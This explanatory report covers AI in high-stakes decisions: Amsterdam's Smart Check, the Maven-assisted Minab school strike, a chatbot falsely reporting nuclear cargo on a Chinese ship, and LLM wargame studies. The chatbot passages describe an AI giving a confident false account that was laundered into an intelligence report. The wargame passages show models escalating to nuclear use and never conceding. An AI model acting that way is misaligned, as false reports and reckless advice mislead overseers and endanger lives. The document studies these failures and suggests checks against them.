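The correction is fitted to past applications, so it can overshoot if new applicants differ from earlier ones. Smart Check's bias reversed, and the model unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. Amsterdam abandoned the project, and the city's register lists September 2023 as the end date.

Amsterdam measured whom Smart Check wrongly flagged and stopped using it when it could not fix the bias, whereas the tax authority dropped its citizenship indicator only when it was no longer useful. But Smart Check had learned from the decisions of Amsterdam's staff, so some of its original bias may have come from them. Staff still do the first screening, and the city could test their decisions for bias in the same way.

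## AI-supported targeting and the strike on the school in Minab

A missile strike, unlike a wrongly reclaimed benefit, cannot be reversed, so any check on a target has to work before the launch. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The public evidence indicates that the missiles were American. The US military had planned its strikes with decision-support software called the Maven Smart System, but people reviewed the target before the launch.

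### What Maven does before a commander approves a target

The US military conceived Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into its weapons systems, according to The Conversation. Palantir, a data-analytics company, built today's Maven Smart System under a contract that Air Force Times values at $1.3 billion.

Suppose intelligence staff have listed a warehouse as a missile store. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals into one display. It classifies the warehouse as a target, helps planners decide how urgent it is, recommends a weapon and generates a strike plan. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise relevant documents. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that planners click, drag and drop, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

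Maven automates much of the acquisition, analysis and selection stages of the four-stage model described in the first section. People supply and label the intelligence beforehand, and commanders set the aims of the campaign. Afterwards, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders review the proposed targets, and a crew launches the weapon. According to The New Indian Express, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the strike, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The reporting on Minab does not contradict him, but the software may already have helped to choose, rank and describe a target by the time a commander sees it.

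### How the school became a target

The school building once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances, according to Just Security. They also painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency continued to label the building as part of the base.

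One American analyst noticed the changes and in 2019 recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times republished as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Much of what is publicly known about the next steps comes from the same investigation.

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack. Talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before, which left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. The Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists and check that the targets served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several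 minutes.

Centcom's civilian-harm team might have reviewed the Minab site next, but nobody from the team did, partly because of staff cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* explains that civilian-harm teams help commanders make sure that targets are military and help draw up "no strike" lists that include schools. The Biden administration expanded this work after a mistaken drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams' staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

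Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have prevented the strike. A team that relied on the targeting database would have seen the same wrong label, but one that set out to list the schools in Minab would have had a good chance of finding this one, because Reuters found it even in Iranian business listings.

The site passed through the remaining human reviews, and confidence in its military label stayed high, according to The New Indian Express's account of Bloomberg's findings. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Satellite photos show blasts also struck at least five buildings in the Guard's compound next door, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

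Counts of the dead vary. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. ProPublica cites Iranian health officials, who counted more than 165 dead and nearly 100 wounded. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, gave the most detailed breakdown, according to Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. He listed at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to fetch their children, a school driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child, for a total of 156.

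### What is established and what officials say anonymously

The investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States was using in the war, according to The Intercept. Commercial satellite images show that years before the strike, the school had separate walls and entrances, and playground markings. Both pieces of evidence are public.

The accounts of the 2019 note, the reliance on Maven and the missing civilian-harm review come from officials who spoke anonymously about a Pentagon inquiry that the government has not released. Some of them were directly involved in the inquiry, but they chose what to disclose, and readers can't check what they left out. The outdated label has further support. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that Centcom created the strike's coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency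 data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, in Minab and on a sports hall in Lamerd. The US denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The mission concluded that American forces in Minab knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The report isn't binding, but it could support later court cases. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

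In *UN Report*, an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) writes that the mission found the US had intentionally targeted the school building. This means that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but not that anyone knew it was a school. The mission's finding of recklessness suggests that no one did.

The military as an organisation could have been reckless even if, as the anonymous officials say, reviewers were confident that the site was military. Recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk, which a confident reviewer doesn't have. But the organisation could have known that its records might be out of date and still attacked without checking them, while each reviewer trusted the label. In that case, it would be hard to find one person who was both aware of the risk and had the final say.

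The UN report also says the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times. If that is correct, somebody had considered the site for reasons besides its old label, which makes it harder to understand why nobody re-examined the building.

### How much the software contributed

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, said the compound would have been on a target list the US had compiled over decades, and they blamed human analysts for missing the change or failing to record it. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

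Albergotti is right that the mistake began with people, but he compares what the analysts did with what software could have done if someone had given it the right task. The software in use combined more than 150 data inputs, and there is no sign that it produced a warning about the school.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why. If they checked less carefully as a result, they made an error of omission. Errors of commission seem less important here, because the wrong label came from the military's own database and Maven passed it on.

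Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing shows its software was at fault. It also denied responsibility for the data that go into Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence. That denial may well be consistent with the contract. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but that users often understand tools like Maven differently from what the contract says. Software can therefore meet its specification while its users rely on a check that doesn't exist. A user test like the one the FDA requires for insulin-dosing advice could have included asking planners which checks they thought Maven had performed.

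Several human reviews gave less protection than their number suggests. Suppose each of five reviewers catches half of all wrong labels (an invented figure). If each relies on separate evidence, only one wrong label in 32 gets past all five. If they all rely on the same database entry, the rest will probably miss any error the first one misses, so nearly half could get through. Each approval can also make the next reviewer more confident without adding evidence, much as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment counted the same image twice.

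The military already had the tool best suited to finding the change, software that could compare old and new satellite images. According to Albergotti, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for such a comparison, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Using the software therefore depended on someone already suspecting a change, and a reviewer who saw only a recent image and an old label had little reason to ask.

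No one knows whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. Planners without Maven might have hit fewer targets on the first day but still included this one, since the Guard's navy was a priority. Or they might have used the extra time to look at the building again.

### Testing the claim of 86 seconds per decision

War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, published an argument that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This figure comes from dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by a thousand, so it reflects how long a decision took only if one team made all the decisions, one after another, on the day of the strikes.

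In reality, different teams can work at the same time, and planners had selected many of the targets in advance. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would also have checked targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The time available per target is the number of teams multiplied by the hours they work, divided by the number of targets. With 1,000 targets and invented staffing, the answer varies widely:

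| Who reviews the targets | Working time | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| One team | 48 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| Twenty teams in parallel | 48 hours | 58 minutes |
| One commander who must approve every target | Two 12-hour days | 86 seconds |

The last row shows why the claim can't simply be dismissed. Analysts may have an hour for each target while the one person with authority to reject it has a minute and a half. Reviewers also do different jobs. In British targeting doctrine, according to the War on the Rocks article, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. A minute might be enough to confirm that somebody has completed a legal review, but not to decide whether the strike would derail peace talks.

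Earlier preparation also doesn't replace an up-to-date review. In Minab, years of preparation produced the wrong label. A target that analysts studied for a week in 2012 may need more checking in 2026 than one they found the day before, because the building could have changed since then.

Preparation probably explains less of the later pace of the strikes. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If they hit about 1,000 on the first day, they hit an average of about 400 a day over the next 11 days. Some of those targets presumably came from intelligence gathered during the war, which left less time to check them.

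To find out how carefully people reviewed the targets, investigators would need time-stamped records of when each reviewer opened a file, how long the review took, which images and databases the reviewer consulted, and how old those sources were. They would also need to know how many people checked each target independently and how many targets reviewers rejected or sent back. As with low override rates in other settings, a low rejection rate alone wouldn't prove careless approval.

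A better test would put files with known errors into a training exercise. The military could label 20 real schools as bases, mix them with 980 military sites, and count how many of the schools reviewers catch under different time limits. This would estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers correct, and show how fast it falls as they have less time. The military should also count the real targets that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20 schools. The laboratory experiments on identifying aircraft are a poor substitute, since their participants saw one picture for a few seconds and worked alone.

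### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system recommends people as targets, while Maven's Minab recommendation concerned a building. The Conversation, citing the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, says the AI-based system works with other automated systems to track the identified people. The Conversation also warns that people who review such recommendations may trust them too much.

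Even if a rule required analysts to examine each target independently, they may rush the examination. To judge how well they did it, investigators would need records of how long analysts spent and what they looked at.

A short check is also less useful when the target is a person rather than a building. Someone who looks at the right satellite image can see a playground within seconds. But a man's membership in an armed group is usually inferred from his contacts, movements and communications, and a quick look at his file may reveal nothing that contradicts the inference. Suppose that a system wrongly marks 5 in every 100 people it recommends (again an invented figure). Reviewers who approve 1,000 recommendations without new information will approve about 50 people who should not be targets, however sincerely they try to check.

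An error rate is meaningful only if it states what counts as an error. At a congressional hearing on military AI reported by Military Times, the researcher Anna Mysyshyn warned that AI would not correct a system whose designers assumed that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target. A test that used the same assumption would count people with those traits as correct targets.

### Why rules for autonomous weapons fit badly

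Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is a sensible response to the fear that a drone or other machine will select and attack a target by itself. Officials can ask whether a person can understand what such a drone will attack and stop it in time.

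Maven recommends targets, and people approve them and order the launch. If the only requirement is that humans can exercise judgement before a weapon is fired, the Minab strike seems to meet it, since several people reviewed the target. They were mistaken because they relied on outdated information, and keeping a person in charge of the weapon does not update that information.

A rule for recommendation systems would have to cover decisions made before a weapon is involved. It could set a maximum age for satellite images, require a second source for any building near civilians, limit the number of targets per reviewer and make the military keep records of each review. None of these requirements depends on how autonomous the software is. At the hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, argued that policymakers should also consider how a system fails in a particular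 environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

The law of armed conflict already applies to software-assisted strikes, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The UN mission judged the Minab strike by that duty, but only after it had happened. A detailed rule would set in advance how much checking is enough, and would give a reviewer grounds to refuse approval when there isn't time for that checking. Mysyshyn told Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

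The US military has reasons to resist strict limits. A missile crew may be about to move, and it would have time to escape if a rule required two days of checking before an attack. But a rule could require more checking for strikes on fixed buildings chosen in advance, since these can usually wait until someone has looked at a new photograph.

### Using AI to check targets

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. War on the Rocks proposes going further with a "live red team", software that continually challenges proposed targets on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

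The case for a simple automatic check is strong. Software can compare old and new images of every building on a target list, not just those someone has doubts about, and search public records for schools and clinics. It can detect a wall that has appeared since the last review without having to interpret the laws of war. Such a check also directly addresses the failure in Minab, where the evidence existed but never reached the people who needed it.

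False alarms would limit how much the checker helps. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have wrong labels, and that the checker flags 9 of them along with 10% of the other 990. Staff would receive 108 warnings, of which one in 12 would be right. If each warning took half an hour to investigate, they would need 54 hours. Ten people could finish in less than a day, but one person would need more than two days without sleep. The cuts to Centcom's civilian-harm team could therefore make even a good checker useless during a fast campaign, because the remaining staff would not have time to act on its warnings.

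This rate of correct warnings is lower than the original sepsis alarm's, but commanders might reasonably accept many false warnings, because a false warning about a fixed target delays a strike, while a correct one could save a school full of children. In a surprise attack, however, even a delay of a few hours is a military disadvantage.

The checker would also miss one wrong label in this example. Reviewers might look less carefully at the 892 targets without warnings, as some Centcom staff apparently did when they expected Maven to find stale intelligence. The checker's display should state what it compared and the dates of the images, such as "No change found between 2012 and 2026", because a green tick could appear just because the software had no recent image. The checker also needs sources other than the targeting database, or it may repeat the old label.

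A broader red team is harder to justify on present evidence. The War on the Rocks article warns that AI can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning could use up the time it saves. If the software advises against a strike but cannot explain why, the commander has no good way to decide whether to follow the advice. Palantir's anomalies are encouraging, but nobody has published how many errors the new features miss or how many false warnings they produce.

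### An inquiry without a published report

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By then, according to officials cited by Bloomberg, the Pentagon had known for months that US forces were responsible. Its full inquiry began in March and by September had been nearly complete for several months.

In October, senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also sought its release. Because the House deadline starts only on completion, it gives the Pentagon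 a reason not to finish the inquiry. In November, Mehr News Agency reported that the Pentagon said it was still investigating, and that Massie had introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. There was no sign by then that the report had been published.

No junior officer has publicly taken the blame, so Minab is not yet a case of a moral crumple zone. It could become one if the report names the people who approved the target but contains little about who shortened the planning, cut the civilian-harm teams and left the analyst's note in a separate system. Those reviewers had formal authority to reject the target, but others decided how much time and information they had.

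The Pentagon also has fewer means of learning from such strikes than it once planned. Its inspector general found in May that the civilian-harm programme had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA asked Congress to add that requirement.

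## Language models in intelligence and crisis strategy

In Minab, software passed on a wrong label that people had left in a database. In another case from the same war, a language model apparently produced the false information itself, and US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on unnamed sources. The US government has published nothing that confirms or denies it.

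### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

According to Ynetnews's summary of CNN's account, in spring 2026 an analyst at a special operations command was examining intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. Its answer, which combined public information with intercepted communications from government databases, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which they circulated.

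The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the operation.

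One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to fighting. The ship's name, the exact date and the real cargo are also unknown.

The chatbot could have been a commercial product or a government one, and accounts differ on how it got the secret material. Most say it drew on government databases, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it a mix of classified and public information. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the chatbot searched the databases, it may have picked the wrong records, and an investigator would need its search log. If the analyst chose the records, the chatbot misread them.

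Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and the Minab strike. Their letter cites public reports, and the material they released does not independently establish either failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Dozens of news articles about the ship therefore add little to what four people told CNN.

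### How the report's format hid the chatbot

Someone who reads an answer in a chatbot's window knows where it came from and can be sceptical. CHIP's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), a Polish commentary, argues that someone who reads the same answer in a standard report has less reason to doubt it, because the report appears to have been through an analyst and arrives by a channel meant for reliable information. The commentary calls this a kind of laundering of authority.

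The second use of AI may have worked perfectly. If the analyst asked for a report saying that the ship carried nuclear components, a faithful draft would say so. Checking the report against the chatbot's first answer would have found no mistake, so someone had to compare it with the manifest and the intercepts.

US intelligence agencies have analytic standards meant to make such a comparison possible. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate information from their own judgements. But a language model can write plausible sentences that appear to meet each requirement, whether or not anyone has done the work. Before such models, careful paragraphs on sources were at least a sign that somebody had spent time examining those sources.

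Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That probably fits the analyst, though nobody has said publicly what the analyst checked. It fits the commanders less well, because they could hardly defer to a machine if they didn't know one was involved. They needed to know that a chatbot had made the central claim, and without that knowledge, training them to distrust chatbots would not have helped.

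The format also doesn't show how many questions analysts asked to get one alarming answer. In a hypothetical example, analysts ask a chatbot about 1,000 ships, one of which carries nuclear components. The chatbot correctly flags that ship but wrongly flags 1% of the others, so the analysts get about 11 alarming answers, 10 of them false. A commander who receives a report about one of the 11 sees only a confident finding about one ship and has no way to know that such findings are usually wrong.

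Marking the particular claims that a model produced, and linking each one to the record it rests on, would be more useful than labelling a whole report "AI-assisted". A reader could then open a ship's manifest to check a claim about its cargo. A label at the top of each report would help at first. But TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in five months, so the label could soon be common. If most reports carry it, readers will learn to ignore it, as judges may do with the standard warning about COMPAS.

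That takes time, and several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Officials also said that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces before someone acts on it.

### The check that worked

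People were in the process to catch mistakes, and a person caught this one. But as CHIP observes, people were also involved at every earlier step. A person asked the question, a person sent out the report, and other people prepared the boarding.

How the officials caught the error is unclear. Perfil says that they rechecked the original data and found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified, but Keating writes that CNN's report does not explain how they caught it. If the military always re-examines the evidence before an armed boarding, the system had a dependable last safeguard, but if one officer just happened to be curious, the next false report might get through.

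One success is also weak evidence about d, the share of errors that reviewers correct. To estimate d, investigators would need to know how many false claims reached commanders and went unnoticed, but unnoticed claims don't lead to an aborted operation that someone could leak. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Even a very low error rate could produce many such errors. If analysts and staff sent 20 million questions and one answer in 100,000 led to a serious false claim in a report (both figures are invented), there would be 200 such reports.

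Automated systems had raised false alarms among senior officials before. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2023) describes AI-powered alert systems that warned military and political leaders in October 2023 that attacks in the Middle East had killed American service members. People on the ground could quickly establish that nobody had died, but a ship's cargo is hard to check at sea without boarding the ship.

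### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the usual example of a person who stops a machine's mistake. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused it. Keating writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said in later interviews that he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction.

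He had several reasons for doubt. A surprise attack meant to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate should have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The staff who watched the satellites' pictures could not see a missile, and ground radar, a separate system, had detected nothing. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because missiles launched from America would have been below the radar's horizon for much of their flight.

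Petrov had only minutes to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to travel from the United States to Russia, and every minute he spent checking left his leaders less time to respond if the attack was real. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had not been sure he was right until 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

The officials who received the report on the Chinese ship probably had more time than Petrov. A cargo ship sailing at 14 knots covers 84 nautical miles in six hours, so they could usually have waited that long and still reached it. CNN did not say where the ship was bound, though, and a nearby port could have left them less time. But they knew less about their warning than Petrov did about his. He was looking at a machine's output, knew the machine's weaknesses, and could compare the output with pictures and radar. The officials had a document that looked like any other,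 and its sources had already been merged into one conclusion.

Petrov's example is less reassuring than the comparison may suggest, because another officer on that shift might have passed the alarm on. He said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers taught to obey orders, and that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education. A false report from Petrov would not necessarily have led to war, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. He got no reward, and the army reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm, even though it should have wanted others to copy his judgement.

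### How researchers put models through a crisis

Researchers also worry that models will give reckless strategic advice. They usually test how a model behaves in a crisis by having it play a government. A prompt describes a country, its aims, its rivals and what has happened so far. The model chooses from a list of actions that might range from opening talks to launching a nuclear strike. A program works out the consequences, adds them to the history, and prompts the model for its next move. Researchers then score each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

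Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early wargame with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries, choosing from 27 kinds of action over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario. All five models escalated, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and tended to build up arms. Nuclear strikes were rare. They came most often from GPT-4-Base, which would be unsuitable for a commander to use because it lacks the later training that teaches chatbots to follow instructions and avoid harm.

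Those games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national-security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in 48 teams. Models then simulated teams facing the same choices. The broad pattern of decisions was similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive, depending on the model and the instructions. In the discussions that the models simulated, the players agreed with each other too easily. Whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

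Both papers tested models that are now obsolete. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing advice by asking seven models for recommendations in 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend milder action when the country in question was China or Russia than when it was the United States or Britain. A model with this tendency might lead both sides to misjudge each other, but only if they used it without modification.

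In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. To imitate accidents in war, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended.

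| Outcome | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons | 95% |
| The crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 76% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use against military forces, while strategic weapons are meant for use against an enemy's homeland. All-out strategic attacks were rare. The models could also make concessions or surrender, but none ever did. At most, they reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost them, but it escalated sharply in games that it knew would end on a certain turn, and it won most of those.

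The 95% figure is alarming, but it applies only to these three models in this game. Payne's scenarios put two nuclear powers in a severe confrontation from the start, while Rivera's included a neutral opening among eight countries. Comparing the two results therefore does not show that models have become more willing to use nuclear weapons. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, and games between the same models are not independent evidence. Perhaps the models treated the exercise as a contest to win, since nobody would die if they lost. The deadline result fits that explanation, although real leaders also sometimes take bigger risks when time is running out.

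The behaviour also depends on how people set the models up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame substantially reduced escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that escalation is not a fixed property of a model, but it is weaker evidence that planners can rely on these changes, because a hurried team might leave them out or write a prompt that encourages escalation.

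### A leader who has a model's advice

None of these experiments shows what a leader would do after reading a model's advice. In Rivera's and Payne's games, a model's choice took effect without a person's approval, as it would in an autonomous system. In Lamparth's, people and models played separately. A leader could ignore the advice, use it to think of options, or accept a recommendation to strike.

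A small calculation shows how much depends on the leader. Suppose that leaders without a model escalate in 10% of crises, and that the model recommends escalation in 60%, regardless of what the leader had in mind. Leaders who were going to escalate give up the idea half the time when the model recommends restraint. The remaining question is how often leaders who were going to hold back let the model persuade them to escalate. These figures are invented too:

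| Share of cautious leaders who follow advice to escalate | Crises in which leaders escalate |
|---|---|
| No model | 10% |
| 1 in 50 | 9% |
| 1 in 5 | 19% |

In the last row, 90% of leaders would have held back without the model. Of these, 60% are advised to escalate and a fifth of that group follow the advice, which adds 10.8 percentage points to the escalation rate. Advice to show restraint prevents 2 points of the escalation that would otherwise have happened, so the rate rises from 10% to 18.8% overall. If only one in 50 cautious leaders follows the advice to escalate, the same model slightly reduces escalation, so the 60% rate alone doesn't determine whether the model raises or lowers it.

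To measure the missing number, researchers could randomly assign teams of experienced officials to play through a simulated crisis with no model, with a model that gives good advice, or with one whose advice contains planted errors. They would record each team's plan before any advice arrived, and then its final decision. The planted errors should include false facts as well as rash recommendations. To test what happened with the ship, researchers should show some teams a false claim in a chatbot window and others the same claim in a standard report.

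Most experiments that gave people military advice from a machine, such as the aircraft tests, involved narrower choices. People were averse to algorithmic advice when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage, which gives some reason to hope that leaders would resist a model that recommended nuclear use. But participants in those experiments knew the advice came from an algorithm, and a recommendation is easier to resist than a false factual claim. A leader can reject advice to board a ship by judging the risk differently, but needs evidence about the cargo to challenge a claim that the ship carries nuclear components.

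Tests of escalation don't measure whether a model misreads evidence. The crisis simulations give the model a description of the world, treat it as true, and examine which actions the model chooses. In CNN's account, the chatbot did not recommend boarding anything. A model that chose peace in every simulation could still misread a manifest, and people who rightly consider nuclear smuggling dangerous would act on the error.

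### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House, they also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and to consider its risks carefully. The position was valuable because it rules out letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own, and because the two countries rarely agree on AI. But it was a political statement, with no way to check that either side complies.

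It also covers only the decision whether to launch. Before a president makes that decision, satellites and software have to detect an attack, analysts have to interpret the data, and advisers have to draw up the options. A country could let AI do nearly all of that and still leave the decision to a person. If the software falsely reported a hundred incoming missiles and gave the president six minutes to decide, he would formally have complete control but much less chance than Petrov had to discover the error.

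US policy was briefly broader. In October 2024, Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, and the accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing" the president's nuclear decisions as well as to carrying them out. The Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and the three senators criticise that decision in their letter. The framework would probably still have allowed what happened with the ship, because a human analyst received the chatbot's answer and passed it on.

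The position also did not cover the ship because the planned operation did not involve using nuclear weapons. Boarding it with conventional forces could still have led to a fight between two nuclear powers, and by the time anyone discussed nuclear weapons, the sailors already killed might have mattered more than the false report. A rule to address that danger would have to apply much earlier. It could require officials to check the original evidence before any armed action against another nuclear power, and forbid them to act on a claim based only on a model's interpretation.

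A military could adopt that rule by itself. An agreement with the other side would be harder, because neither government can inspect how the other's analysts write their reports. The two governments could still tell each other quickly when an operation is based on a mistake. After CNN's report, Chinese analysts quoted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) called for China and the United States to work together on AI safety. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and is not a statement by the Chinese government. One of the analysts, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned about the risk of putting speed before verification, and some American intelligence officials told CNN something similar.

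## Algorithms in business strategy

Officials could check the claim about the Chinese ship's cargo against its manifest. But a company advised to enter a market, buy a rival or change its prices may have to wait years for the results, and even then may not be able to tell whether the advice was good.

### Why bad strategic advice is hard to detect

A board may make only three big strategic decisions a year, while a court makes thousands of bail decisions. Suppose an algorithm advises the board on all three and, over ten years, gets six of its 30 recommendations wrong (invented figures). If the directors rejected three of those six, the best estimate of d, the share of errors that reviewers correct, is 0.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the directors catch most of the errors or few of them. In the Kenyan clinics, where there were 115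 harmful recommendations, the range for d was about 0.33 to 0.51. The board's software, members and market will also have changed over the decade, so the six errors are barely comparable.

Even this requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. If the directors reject advice to buy a rival, nobody sees how the merged company would have done, just as nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. If they accept the advice and profits fall, the cause may be the advice, a recession or a bad manager.

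Competitors also respond to what a company does. Suppose a shop buys phone covers for $7 and sells 100 a week at $10, making $300. A chatbot recommends a price of $9, sales rise to 160, and the shop makes $320. Then the shop across the street cuts its price too, sales fall to 110, and the profit drops to $220. Past sales data would not have revealed this, because the other shop had no reason to cut its price before. Medical software that looks for tumours is much easier to test, because tumours do not respond to it.

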